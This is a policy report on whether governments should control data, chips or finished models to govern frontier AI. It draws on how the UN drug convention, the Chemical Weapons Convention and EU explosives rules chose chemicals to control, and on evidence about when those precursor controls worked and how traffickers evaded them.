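# Data, Chips or Models: Where to Place Controls on Frontier AI

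## What is being controlled, and what makes a good control point?

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as those behind the chatbots and coding agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A government that wants to influence who builds or uses them can restrict the data they learn from, the specialised chips that train and run them, or access to the finished models. Each of these is a control point, a stage in making or using something where a rule can be applied.

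The United States has tried controlling both chips and models. It has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and in June 2026 it restricted exports of two finished models. According to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the country. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. The models stayed off for 18 days, according to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. This fits a wider trend described by Li (2026), in *AI's new gatekeepers*, of governments increasingly wanting a say in when frontier models are released and who may use them.

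Whether chips, data or models make the best target for controls depends on what the government is trying to achieve and on how models are made.

### How a frontier model is made and used

Data, algorithms and compute are the three technical inputs to a model. The data are mostly text and images from the internet, plus a growing amount of synthetic data generated by models or other programs. Algorithms are the procedures, written as code, that determine the model's design and how it learns. Compute means both the computing work and the chips that do it. Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) adds a further input, the skilled people who combine the other three.

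Training a model produces a very large set of numbers called weights. The model is a network of simple processing units, and each weight sets the strength of one connection between them. During pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, the network repeatedly predicts the next word in a stretch of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, says that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and puts the computing bill for a frontier training run at about $500 million. In post-training, developers train the model further on narrower data and use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs such as a correct proof or working code.

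Developers have found that prediction error falls along a smooth power-law curve as they add compute and data, so they can forecast roughly how much a larger training run will reduce error. Lower error has generally come with broader abilities, because predicting varied text well takes some grasp of its subject matter. However, Sastry and colleagues caution that the curves poorly predict when any particular skill will appear.

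Developers keep buying chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold. A 2024 study estimates that algorithms have also become two to six times more efficient each year, so reaching a given capability takes less compute. Multiplying the growth in compute by the gain in efficiency gives the leading developers the equivalent of a 10- to 30-fold increase in compute each year.

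Running a finished model is called inference. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training took, but popular models answer millions of people, and Sastry and colleagues conclude that most AI compute goes to inference. Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight, and nobody can recall the weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface. These developers can refuse a customer, watch for abuse or shut off all access, as happened in June.

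### Four aims that point to different controls

"Controlling AI" can mean at least four things, and a rule that serves one of them may be useless for another.

A government may want to deny frontier AI to a rival state, which is the main purpose of the American chip controls. The rival has money, engineers and patience, and wants AI at scale for its armed forces and economy. It therefore needs tens of thousands of chips, so a chip control can hurt it even if some shipments get through. Keeping the rival a year or two behind may be enough. The future of the American controls is undecided. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, describes a choice between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement.

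Stopping misuse by small groups is almost the opposite problem. A criminal gang that wants help with a cyberattack, or a cell that wants help with a pathogen, needs only one copy of a model's weights, or one account, and doesn't have to train a frontier model itself. Sastry and colleagues note that a single copy of a model runs on relatively little compute, so the computer running it is extremely difficult to find. Keeping these groups a year behind the frontier doesn't help if last year's model was already dangerous. A dangerous model may also be small. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the longer paper, give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can. Its training took fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. A compute rule strict enough to catch a harmful model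 of that size would also catch many harmless ones.

Sometimes a regulator only wants to decide which developers to oversee, not to deny them anything. It needs an easy way to separate the few companies that should report their safety tests from the thousands that need not. A training-compute threshold, such as the 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act, does this. The sorting can be rough, since a company included by mistake only has to do some extra paperwork, but the measure must be hard for companies to manipulate.

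Slowing the frontier means restricting the leading developers, including the government's own national champions. They already have the chips, so controls would have to cover how they use them. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing work and move some of it away from research into stronger models. In their illustration, such research drops from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, with 51% going to customers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, would track the models instead. In a post quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he suggests that developers compare perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in reply, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but noted that the measure takes no account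 of reinforcement learning. This omission matters because much recent progress has come from post-training.

### Why compute is easier to control than the rest

The standard case for acting on chips comes from Sastry and colleagues, who give four properties that make compute governable.

Large clusters of AI chips are detectable. The cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips that Amazon announced in 2023 would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Such facilities need permits and power lines, and they show up in satellite images. But most large data centres also do plenty of work unrelated to AI, and an inspector outside the fence cannot tell whether one is training a model or running other software, such as a payroll system.

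Compute is also excludable, meaning its holder can keep others from using it. Whoever has the chip can unplug it, and a chip that is busy with one customer's work cannot do another's at the same time.

Compute is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. This is the weakest of the four claims when applied to models rather than hardware. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that there is no agreed method for measuring the compute that went into a given model, that companies do not always track it, and that a developer could say it had spread the compute over several models or wasted much of it. Counts of training compute also leave out inference, even though using more compute at inference now makes models noticeably better.

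The last property is concentrated supply. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, TSMC in Taiwan made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depended on lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon) from a single supplier, ASML in the Netherlands. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI chips. A control point is a chokepoint if few suppliers run it and users cannot easily bypass it. A government can police a handful of firms far more easily than thousands of customers. The rest of the industry is much more crowded. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 model developers and used public documents to trace ties among about 9,700 organisations.

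Sastry and colleagues rated the other ingredients, and the finished model, on the same four properties. Algorithms came out low on detectability and no higher than medium on anything else. The other ratings were:

| | Compute | Data | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Low | Low |
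| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | High |

These are judgements, and several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI. Heim and colleagues say it is healthy to suspect bias for that reason. Still, the basic contrast is hard to dispute. Data, algorithms and weights are all information. Copying them costs almost nothing, the original owner still has them, and a copy on a hard drive gives off no heat and needs no permit. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

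Developers can keep data and trained models secret for a while, which is presumably why both rate "medium" and not "low" for excludability. Developers also act as if their methods are worth hiding. METR, an outside evaluator with unusual access, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) without most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic had removed that evidence on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

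The trained model is the unusual case in the table. Few companies can make a frontier model, so its supply is as concentrated as that of chips. The maker can cut off users while the weights stay on its servers, but not after they are published or stolen. The June shutdown showed that control is limited even before publication, because Anthropic could cut off everyone but had no quick way to cut off only the people the order covered.

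This shows only that chip controls could work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that existing policies assume that the technical means to check and enforce such rules exist, without demonstrating them.

### What chemical control adds to the test

The four properties describe how easily a government can control an input, but not whether it would gain anything by doing so. The control of precursors, the chemicals used to make illegal drugs and chemical weapons, is a better guide to that question. Sastry and colleagues mention the Chemical Weapons Convention, in a footnote, as a precedent for governing a dangerous technology through its inputs. Officials who restrict a chemical face four further questions, which also apply to AI.

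One question about a possible control point is whether the product requires that input. Frontier models have so far required enormous amounts of compute, but the amount needed for a given level of ability can change. OpenAI's GPT-5 beat its predecessor GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, although it probably took less compute to train.

People can also get around a control through substitution, which means replacing the controlled input with an uncontrolled one. A drug maker who loses access to one chemical looks for another way to make the same drug. An AI developer who lacks human-written data can try synthetic data, and one who lacks chips can try distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who used as few as 1,000 examples from leading models to fine-tune highly capable ones. Because distillation requires an existing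 stronger model, it helps followers catch up but cannot by itself push the frontier forward.

Controls are also harder to apply to things with many lawful uses. A government can easily ban a chemical that has hardly any legitimate buyers. If whole industries use the chemical, officials have to watch instead for diversion, the movement of goods from lawful trade to forbidden users. AI is more like the second case. Nearly everything that people do with chips, text and models is lawful, so a broad restriction falls mainly on people who have done nothing wrong.

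A control's effectiveness also depends on how fast users can adapt compared with how fast officials can revise the rule. If algorithmic efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year, after two years a developer needs between a quarter and a thirty-sixth of the original compute to reach the same capability. Chipmakers adapt far more slowly, since the most advanced lithography machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. A chip control can therefore keep restricting access to hardware even as any given task requires less of it.

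Put together, these considerations make a test of eight questions for any control point:

1. Can inspectors detect the thing, and its use?
2. Can its holder, or the state, keep particular people from having it?
3. Can inspectors measure it in a way that is hard to fudge?
4. Do few enough suppliers provide it for a government to police them?
5. Is it necessary for the capability that causes concern?
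6. What can replace it, and at what cost?
7. How much of its use is lawful?
8. How fast can users adapt, compared with the people who write the rules?

An input doesn't have to meet every criterion, and how much each criterion matters depends on the aim. For deciding whom to oversee, measurement matters most and exclusion hardly matters. Denying an input to a rival state requires concentrated supply and slow substitution, but some leakage is tolerable. Stopping small groups is hardest because one copy may be all a group needs, so exclusion must be nearly complete. Slowing the frontier requires detecting use as well as possession, because frontier companies own their chips legally.

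## How did drug and weapons treaties choose which chemicals to control?

Illegal drug makers need many of the same chemicals as paint factories, pharmaceutical companies and waterworks. Article 12 of the UN's 1988 convention on drug trafficking therefore has governments watch the trade in these chemicals for diversion to illegal use, rather than ban them. The convention now binds 191 states and the European Union. The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993, and the EU's rules on chemicals for home-made explosives deal with the same problem in different ways. In each case, officials had to decide which chemicals to list and how much to burden lawful buyers.

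### What Article 12 covers

The article's title refers to substances "frequently used in the illicit manufacture" of drugs, which covers two kinds of chemical. A precursor, in the narrow sense, becomes part of the drug, as pseudoephedrine, a decongestant in cold medicines, becomes part of methamphetamine. Essential chemicals have other uses in the process and mostly don't end up in the product. They include solvents such as acetone and toluene, and potassium permanganate, an oxidiser used in making cocaine and treating drinking water. Essential chemicals are generally harder to control because the lawful trade is enormous and one solvent can often replace another.

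The convention lists chemicals in two tables. Table I holds mostly precursors in the narrow sense, although it also includes potassium permanganate, and Table II holds mostly solvents and acids. The treaty text published by UNODC (1988), the UN's drugs and crime office, contains no separate criteria for the two tables. The main practical difference is that importing countries have a right to advance notice of shipments only for Table I chemicals, though many request it for both tables.

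### How a chemical gets onto the list

Any government that is party to the convention can propose listing a chemical, as can the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a panel of 13 independent members. The proposal goes to the UN Secretary-General, who circulates it for comment, and INCB then assesses the chemical. INCB has to find that traffickers frequently use it to make a controlled drug, and that this manufacture causes health or social problems serious enough to warrant international action. It also has to consider how large, important and varied the lawful uses are, and how easily lawful users and drug makers could each switch to something else. As part of the assessment, INCB predicts how listing would affect both groups.

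The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 governments, decides whether to list a chemical by a two-thirds majority of its members. It must accept INCB's scientific findings but can weigh any other factor it thinks relevant. A listing takes full effect 180 days after the Secretary-General announces it, and any party can ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to reverse it. Governments use the same procedure to remove a chemical or move it between the tables.

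There is no formula for weighing these criteria. The availability of alternatives is the hardest to judge, because a control does little harm to industry if companies can easily switch to another chemical, but it also achieves little if traffickers can do the same. The ideal candidate is a chemical that industry can replace and traffickers can't, though such a chemical may not exist.

Requiring frequent use also delays control, since traffickers must already have adopted a chemical before INCB can recommend listing it. The vote and the notice period add to the delay. In March 2024 the Commission voted to list 18 chemicals, according to INCB's *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment Frequently Used in the Illicit Manufacture* (2025). Two were fentanyl precursors, and the other 16 were designer precursors with no known lawful use, so there was no industry to protect. Even so, the listing took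 effect only on 3 December, more than eight months after the vote. It brought the total to 51 chemicals. INCB has asked the World Customs Organization to give each new chemical its own customs code, which would make it easier to follow in trade statistics, but the next edition of the codes doesn't come out until 2028.

### Watching a lawful trade

Article 12 largely lets each country decide how to control chemicals within its borders. Governments must monitor domestic manufacture and distribution, using whatever measures they "deem appropriate". They can choose to license producers or stop firms from holding more stock than normal business requires. The stricter obligations concern international trade.

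The most basic of these is record-keeping. Invoices, cargo manifests and customs papers must give the chemical's name as it appears in the tables, the quantity, the exporter, the importer and, if known, the final recipient. Governments must ensure that these papers are kept for at least two years and that inspectors can see them. The records help investigators trace a seized drum back to whoever sold it, which gives sellers a reason to be careful, but they don't stop a diversion while it is happening.

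Quantity thresholds spare small buyers the paperwork. Article 12 sets no thresholds, so governments set their own. The EU's Regulation 273/2004, for example, waives its registration, documentation and customer-declaration duties for potassium permanganate transactions totalling up to 100 kg a year. A trafficker can get around a threshold by dividing a large order among several buyers, so how well it works depends on the system for adding up purchases.

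Customer checks rely on the sellers. Manufacturers, importers, exporters, wholesalers and retailers must all report suspicious orders to the authorities. INCB counts an order as suspicious if something unusual or dishonest about it gives reason to believe the chemical is going to a drug laboratory. A seller knows what its regular customers normally buy, which a ministry usually doesn't, but this arrangement assumes the seller is honest.

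To judge whether an order is too big, officials in the exporting country also need to know how much the importing country could plausibly use. The Commission has therefore asked governments to estimate their yearly lawful needs for four precursors of amphetamine-type drugs, including ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. By November 2024, 185 governments had supplied at least one estimate, but the quality was poor. More than 45 countries and territories had figures over ten years old, and several reported needs far above anything they had imported.

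Romania shows that even a recent estimate can be wrong. Its stated need for raw ephedrine rose from 1 ton in 2021 to over 8 tons in 2022. In 2023, authorities in four countries broke up a group that had used medicines from a Romanian company to make and distribute at least 4.7 tons of methamphetamine. Romania then cut its estimate to zero. INCB suspects that the company's stated requirements had pushed up the estimate, which officials would have used as a limit to catch the company.

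The most developed tool is advance notice. Before a Table I chemical is exported, the exporting government tells the importing government who is sending it, who will receive it, the quantity, and the expected dispatch date and point of entry. It has to give this notice only if the importing government has formally asked for it, as 122 governments had by November 2024. The notices go through PEN Online (Pre-Export Notification Online), which INCB launched in 2006. An official in the importing country can check that the buyer exists and holds a permit, and can object before the goods leave.

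PEN Online handled over 34,000 planned shipments in 2025, according to Mishra's *UN drug alert stops shipment that could have made 1.6 billion lethal*. INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025) reports about 500,000 notices since the system's launch, 85% of which the receiving governments had viewed. The system tracked 32,000 tons plus 5 billion litres of chemicals in 2024, which gives some idea of how much lawful trade officials have to look through.

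In the year to November 2024, importing governments objected to 8% of notices. Most of these objections were administrative, and most of the shipments later went ahead, so the number of objections is a poor measure of how much diversion the system prevents. Individual cases are more informative. In March 2025 governments used PEN Online to stop 3 tons of a fentanyl precursor, enough for an estimated 1.4 to 3.3 tons of the drug, according to the UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026). The chemical was one of those added to Table I three months before, so a year earlier the treaty would not have required the exporting government to give notice.

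A French case had the opposite result. In January 2024 France gave notice of a shipment to Libya of 500 kg each of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. Both companies involved appeared to be new to the trade, and Libya had no lawful need for either chemical in raw form. The Libyan authorities found that the import permit was forged and objected within the deadline. But the French authorities had already released the goods after receiving an email, supposedly from a Libyan health ministry official, that vouched for the order. The shipment never reached Libya, and there is no record of it leaving the EU. INCB believes that someone diverted it within the EU, where sales between member states don't count as international trade.

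For chemicals outside the two tables, INCB has run a system called PEN Online Light since October 2022. Announcing shipments through it is voluntary, and governments can object to these shipments too. In 2024 the system tracked over 700 shipments weighing more than 136,000 tons. Caustic soda and acetic acid, both ordinary industrial goods, are among the chemicals that appear most often.

### How cold medicine became a gap

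The last paragraph of Article 12 exempts pharmaceutical preparations. It also exempts other mixtures if nobody can easily use or recover the listed chemical in them. On a plain reading, medicines are exempt even when the chemical is easy to use or recover.

Traffickers can extract pseudoephedrine from cold tablets, and it is the same chemical that is sold in drums. The argument for exempting the tablets is that they have millions of lawful users and that health regulators already supervise the companies that make them. For precursor control, INCB now defines a pharmaceutical preparation as one from which people can readily use or recover the precursor. Any other mixture with that property would not qualify for the exemption.

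The United States also exempted approved medicines from its 1988 precursor law, but Congress narrowed the exemption in several steps during the 1990s. The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 then moved pseudoephedrine products behind the counter. A shop may sell a customer at most 3.6 grams a day, and the customer may buy at most 9 grams at retail in 30 days. Buyers show identification and sign a logbook, which the shop keeps for at least two years. These records, thresholds and customer checks are much the same as those Article 12 applies to bulk trade, but they apply to people buying cold medicine.

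The international exemption still stands. INCB has urged governments to control these medicines in the same way as the raw chemicals, but exporters do not systematically give notice of them, so officials see only part of the lawful trade. Seizures of pseudoephedrine preparations reached nearly 1.8 tons in 2023, more than four times the 2018 figure. The lawful trade is still far larger, with exporters giving notice of almost 1,700 tons of pseudoephedrine, in bulk and in medicines, in the year to November 2024.

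Medicines can also provide cover for diverting the raw chemical, because a drug manufacturer has a good reason to buy it and can record all of it as used. INCB describes a consignment of 3.96 million capsules that an Indian company made for South Sudan. Each should have contained 120 mg of pseudoephedrine, but the samples that chemists tested contained none. The authorities later arrested the company's director on charges of diverting 475 kg of pseudoephedrine, almost exactly the amount the capsules should have contained.

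In 2024 New Zealand loosened its rules by moving cold and flu medicines containing pseudoephedrine from prescription-only to pharmacist-only sale. The pharmacist must consult with each patient and record their name and address. The country did not change its border restrictions.

### Grading chemicals by their lawful use

The trade controls in Article 12 apply only to chemicals on the list. The Chemical Weapons Convention starts from purpose instead. It prohibits any toxic chemical or precursor, listed or not, unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. DOSH's *Risalah Konvensyen Pensenjataan Kimia* (2025), a Malaysian government brochure, reproduces the permitted purposes, which are peaceful uses (such as industry, farming, research and medicine), protection against chemical weapons, military uses that don't depend on toxicity, and law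 enforcement, including riot control.

The convention's lists, called schedules, tell inspectors where to look. The OPCW, which carries out the inspections, states in its *Annex on Chemicals* that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". A state that invents a new nerve agent for use as a weapon has therefore broken the treaty even if the agent is unlisted. A new drug precursor, by contrast, stays outside Article 12's trade controls until the Commission votes to add it.

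The three schedules sort chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much lawful use they have. Schedule 1 is for chemicals with little or no permitted use, such as the nerve agent sarin, and for precursors only one step away from such a weapon. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk, but industry doesn't produce them in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals may have been used as weapons themselves, but industry may make them in bulk. One example is phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War that is now a raw material for plastics.

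The rules loosen from Schedule 1 to Schedule 3. No state may hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and every declared Schedule 1 facility is open to routine inspection, as vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* notes. For Schedules 2 and 3, the duties depend on tonnage. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), a guide for British sites, gives the amounts of Schedule 2 chemicals above which a site must declare its activities. The *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities related to such Chemicals*, a copy of the treaty text on acts.co.za, gives the amount for Schedule 3. India's national authority for the convention, NACWC, lists the higher amounts at which inspections become possible. In the table, part A of Schedule 2 contains toxic chemicals and part B contains precursors.

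| Chemical | Site declares above (per year) | Inspection possible above (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, part A, marked with an asterisk | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, part A, others | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

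Like the tonnage thresholds for chemicals, a training-compute threshold exempts AI developers below a certain size. But the tonnage thresholds vary by a factor of 200,000 depending on the chemical, while a compute threshold is the same regardless of what the model can do.

The last two rows cover chemicals that nobody has singled out as dangerous. According to vLex, they are included to identify plants capable of making chemical weapons or their precursors. Chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine have a lower threshold because these elements occur in many of the known agents. In effect, governments are declaring their industrial capacity as well as their stocks.

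Inspectors can visit only a small share of these plants. The treaty text reproduced by FAS limits each country's inspections for Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals combined to three a year plus 5% of its declared sites, or 20 a year, whichever is lower. A country with 100 declared sites would get at most eight visits a year. One with 1,000 would get at most 20, so any given site would have about a one in fifty chance of being visited that year.

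The schedules also list chemicals more broadly than the drug tables do. A single entry can cover a whole family, including every combination of certain chemical groups attached to the same core. States had declared 2,236 different scheduled chemicals by the end of 2023, according to NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals*, while the drug convention covered 51 chemicals a year later. INCB now recommends that governments list drug precursors by family too, and Canada and China took steps toward doing so in 2024.

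### Limiting what the public can buy

Tonnage thresholds suit a treaty concerned mainly with state weapons programmes, but a bomb maker may need only a few bottles from a shop. The EU's Regulation 2019/1148 on explosives precursors, which has applied since February 2021, therefore restricts sales to the public by concentration. Shops may not sell ordinary customers hydrogen peroxide stronger than 12% by weight, nitric acid stronger than 3% or sulphuric acid stronger than 15%. Weaker products remain on sale because they are enough for most households that want a disinfectant or a cleaner.

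Member states may license individuals with a good reason to buy stronger concentrations, up to 35% for hydrogen peroxide, 10% for nitric acid and 40% for sulphuric acid. They cannot license purchases of some other restricted chemicals, such as the chlorates. Acetone has too many everyday uses to restrict in this way, so it has no concentration limit, but sellers must still report suspicious transactions within 24 hours.

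Professionals can buy the stronger products without a licence, but the seller must check who they are, what their business is and how they intend to use the chemical, and keep this information for 18 months. If the intended use doesn't fit the business, the seller is supposed to treat the order as suspicious. A shop assistant or sales clerk therefore has to make much the same judgement that Article 12 requires of a chemical exporter, usually with less time and less knowledge of the customer.

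## Did precursor controls work, and how were they evaded?

Precursor controls have sometimes badly disrupted drug markets, but most of those that researchers have measured did not work. The fullest count is in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025), a systematic review of studies that tracked measures such as prices, purity and hospital admissions before and after a control took effect. The reviewers classed 14 of 37 interventions as effective and 23 as ineffective. The best of the 14 doubled the price of a drug or halved hospital admissions. The reviewers conclude that drug makers always adapt eventually, though this took anywhere from a few months to many years.

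### How the studies measured an effect

The review covers 26 studies published between 2003 and 2023, and all but two are interrupted time series. In this design, researchers model the usual trend in a regularly recorded measure, such as the monthly purity of street heroin, and test whether its level shifted when the control began. Many also track a drug the control did not affect, because a general change in policing or drug use would show up in both series. An unrelated event in the same months can still produce the same shift, and the reviewers judged that risk high in seven studies.

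Giommoni and colleagues did not calculate an average effect because the 37 interventions were too different for one to mean much. By their count, wholesale controls were effective more often (five of ten) than retail controls (seven of 25). In the other two cases, the authorities closed a company that was diverting chemicals, and both closures worked. "Effective" covers quite different results, though. For some retail rules, it means that police found fewer laboratories, although the drug's price did not change.

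The table compares some of the cases. The figures for 1995 come from *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009), those for the state limits on cold medicine from *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013), and the rest from the review.

| Control | Drug | Measured change | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US wholesale law, 1989 | Heroin | Price up 93%, purity down 40% | 2 to 5 years |
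| US wholesale law, 1989 | Cocaine | Price up 36%, purity down 4% | 1 to 2 years |
| US action against suppliers, 1995 | Methamphetamine | Price tripled, purity down from 90% to 20% | 4 months for price, about 18 for purity |
| US control of sodium permanganate, 2006 | Cocaine | Price up 100%, past-year use down 32% | Little or no recovery after 5 to 8 years |
| Mexican company closure, 2007 | Methamphetamine | Treatment admissions in Mexico down 56% | Until 2008 |
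| US state limits on cold medicine, 2004–2006 | Methamphetamine | Laboratories down 36%, no change found in price or use | – |
| US control of acetic anhydride mixtures, 2005 | Heroin | None found | – |

### Controls that removed an ingredient

The US Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act of 1989 put much the same duties on companies as Article 12 of the UN convention, including 15 days' notice of large imports and exports. It covered the main precursors of methamphetamine, as well as acetic anhydride, used to make heroin, and potassium permanganate, used to make cocaine. Supplies of all three drugs shrank. Because most heroin in the United States came from Mexico and Southeast Asia, the researchers who studied the law think it disrupted production there.

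The heroin estimate is less secure than its size suggests because it comes from a single study with no comparison drug. James K. Cunningham led that study and eleven others on precursor controls, and these twelve studies supply many of the review's positive findings. Giommoni (2024) examined all twelve in *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*. He called them one of the most substantial contributions in the field, but objected that they made premature assumptions about when a control would take effect and disregarded other explanations for sudden market changes.

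Dobkin and Nicosia studied a government effort in mid-1995 to cut off suppliers of methamphetamine precursors. Hospital admissions related to the drug fell by half and use among people under arrest fell by 55%, but property and violent crime did not fall substantially. A federal law restricting ephedrine tablets took effect that August, and Cunningham's team credits it with a drop in methamphetamine purity of about 68 percentage points. The review counts the action against suppliers and the law as two successes, but the two sets of studies may well describe the same crash.

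The longest-lasting result came from controlling a substitute chemical. After the 1989 law restricted potassium permanganate, cocaine makers could use sodium permanganate instead. American production and exports of sodium permanganate surged in the early 2000s, and in 2006 the US government controlled it too. Cocaine purity fell by 35% and the price doubled. Three studies tracked different measures for five, seven and eight years and found little or no recovery.

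Giommoni and colleagues suggest that this control lasted, when those on methamphetamine usually faded within two years, because cocaine and heroin makers have fewer alternative chemicals and cannot move production as easily. Methamphetamine makers can change their recipe, use different precursors or move the laboratory. They also think that such a large effect needs more proof, and quote the drug-policy researcher Jonathan Caulkins, who called the findings "unprecedented and wholly unanticipated". Giommoni and colleagues propose checking whether cocaine also became scarcer in other countries that buy it from South America, as it should have if the American rule disrupted production.

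Closing one company can do more than a national ban. In 2007 Mexican authorities closed Unimed Pharm Chem de México, accused its head of importing pseudoephedrine on falsified permits, and seized more than $200 million in cash. Admissions for methamphetamine treatment fell by 56% in Mexico and 48% in Texas. Mexico then banned pseudoephedrine almost completely in 2008, and researchers found a further 15% fall in admissions in Mexico but no effect in the United States. The comparison is a little unfair to the ban, because the largest known source had already gone and the ban may have kept new ones from replacing it.

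### Why most controls failed

Some of the 23 ineffective controls covered chemicals that traffickers were not using. The 1989 law restricted pure acetic anhydride but not mixtures containing it, and in 2005 the US government extended the restrictions to mixtures of more than 20%. Heroin prices and purity did not change, probably because heroin makers rarely used mixtures. The rule may still have been useful if it removed a fallback before anyone needed it, but a time series would show no effect in that case, just as it would for a useless rule. The surge in sodium permanganate is an example of what can happen when a fallback is left uncontrolled.

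A more common mistake was to aim at small producers. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 American states limited sales of cold medicine, two years or less before the federal limits took effect. Because the states acted on different dates, Dobkin and colleagues could compare states with and without a law in the same month, which is stronger evidence than a single national series. They estimate that the laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36% and domestic production by about 25%. Production fell less because most of the lost laboratories were small. They found no rise in price and no fall in positive drug tests at workplaces and hospitals, so users seem to have bought methamphetamine made elsewhere. Having fewer laboratories was still a benefit, because they leave toxic waste behind.

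In a 2023 study summarised in the review, Freylejer and Orr estimate that the state laws more than doubled the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States. Mexican producers did not face that increase, and their estimated market share grew from about 60% to between 75% and 85% in areas near the border, and from 40% to between 60% and 75% in the areas farthest from it. Freylejer and Orr estimate that the extra imports cancelled 62% to 83% of the price increase that the laws would otherwise have caused. According to the review's table, prices still rose by 30% to 55%, whereas Dobkin and colleagues found no rise. The two studies therefore differ on how much of the effect on prices remained, but both found that imports replaced much of the lost production.

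Federal law had helped push producers towards pharmacies. The 1989 law regulated ephedrine and pseudoephedrine as bulk powder but left tablets alone. The next law, which took effect in 1995, covered tablets in which ephedrine was the only active ingredient. A 1996 law extended the rules to products that contained pseudoephedrine or combined ephedrine with other medicines, but exempted blister packs. A law passed in 2000 lowered the permitted quantities but kept that exemption. According to Dobkin and colleagues, each law led producers to switch to whatever was still unregulated. Congress took 17 years to extend the rules from powder to blister packs, and each step affected more ordinary customers than the one before.

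In other cases, supply from neighbouring countries replaced what the controls had cut off. Canada began licensing its precursor trade in 2003. Methamphetamine sold in the United States then became purer, apparently because Mexican producers replaced the Canadian supply. The Czech Republic tightened its rules on medicines in 2009, but neither arrests nor poisonings fell. The researchers there think that the trade passed from small producers to better-organised criminal groups, which bought medicines in countries with looser rules. This is worse than having no effect, because police find these groups harder to deal with.

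In Queensland, Australia, pharmacists began recording pseudoephedrine sales in a shared electronic system in 2005. Police detections of laboratories fell gradually at first, then rose sharply once 90% of pharmacies had joined. This pattern is hard to interpret because police practices and production methods were changing at the same time, and high-quality methamphetamine was arriving from Asia.

How far these lessons apply today is uncertain. Twenty of the 26 studies are American and 23 concern methamphetamine. The newest control in the review dates from 2010, and no study covers fentanyl. No study examines enforcement closely, so some of the rules that failed may have been sound but unenforced.

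### Chemicals made to get around the list

Since 2010, avoiding the controls altogether has become easier. Instead of smuggling a listed chemical, a trafficker can order a designer precursor, a close relative altered just enough that the list does not cover it. Some suppliers sell "masked" precursors, in which the controlled chemical carries an extra chemical group that the buyer can easily remove. Drug makers can also start from a pre-precursor and make the controlled precursor themselves.

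In the year to November 2024, governments used INCB's information-sharing system to report more than 500 seizures and other incidents involving 147 different chemicals. At most 22 of those chemicals (less than 15%) were under international control. These figures count types of chemical, not tonnes, so a few controlled chemicals could still account for much of what traffickers use. But they show how many options a drug maker has when one chemical becomes hard to buy.

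Designer precursors are easy to ban, since industry rarely needs them, but hard to keep up with. Most of the tools officials use to monitor ordinary chemicals depend on lawful trade. If only traffickers buy a chemical, honest sellers have no ordinary orders to compare a suspicious one with, and estimates of a country's lawful needs are no use because there are none. Customs officers may also have no legal grounds to stop the chemical until its listing takes effect, and chemists can use the months of delay to alter the molecule again.

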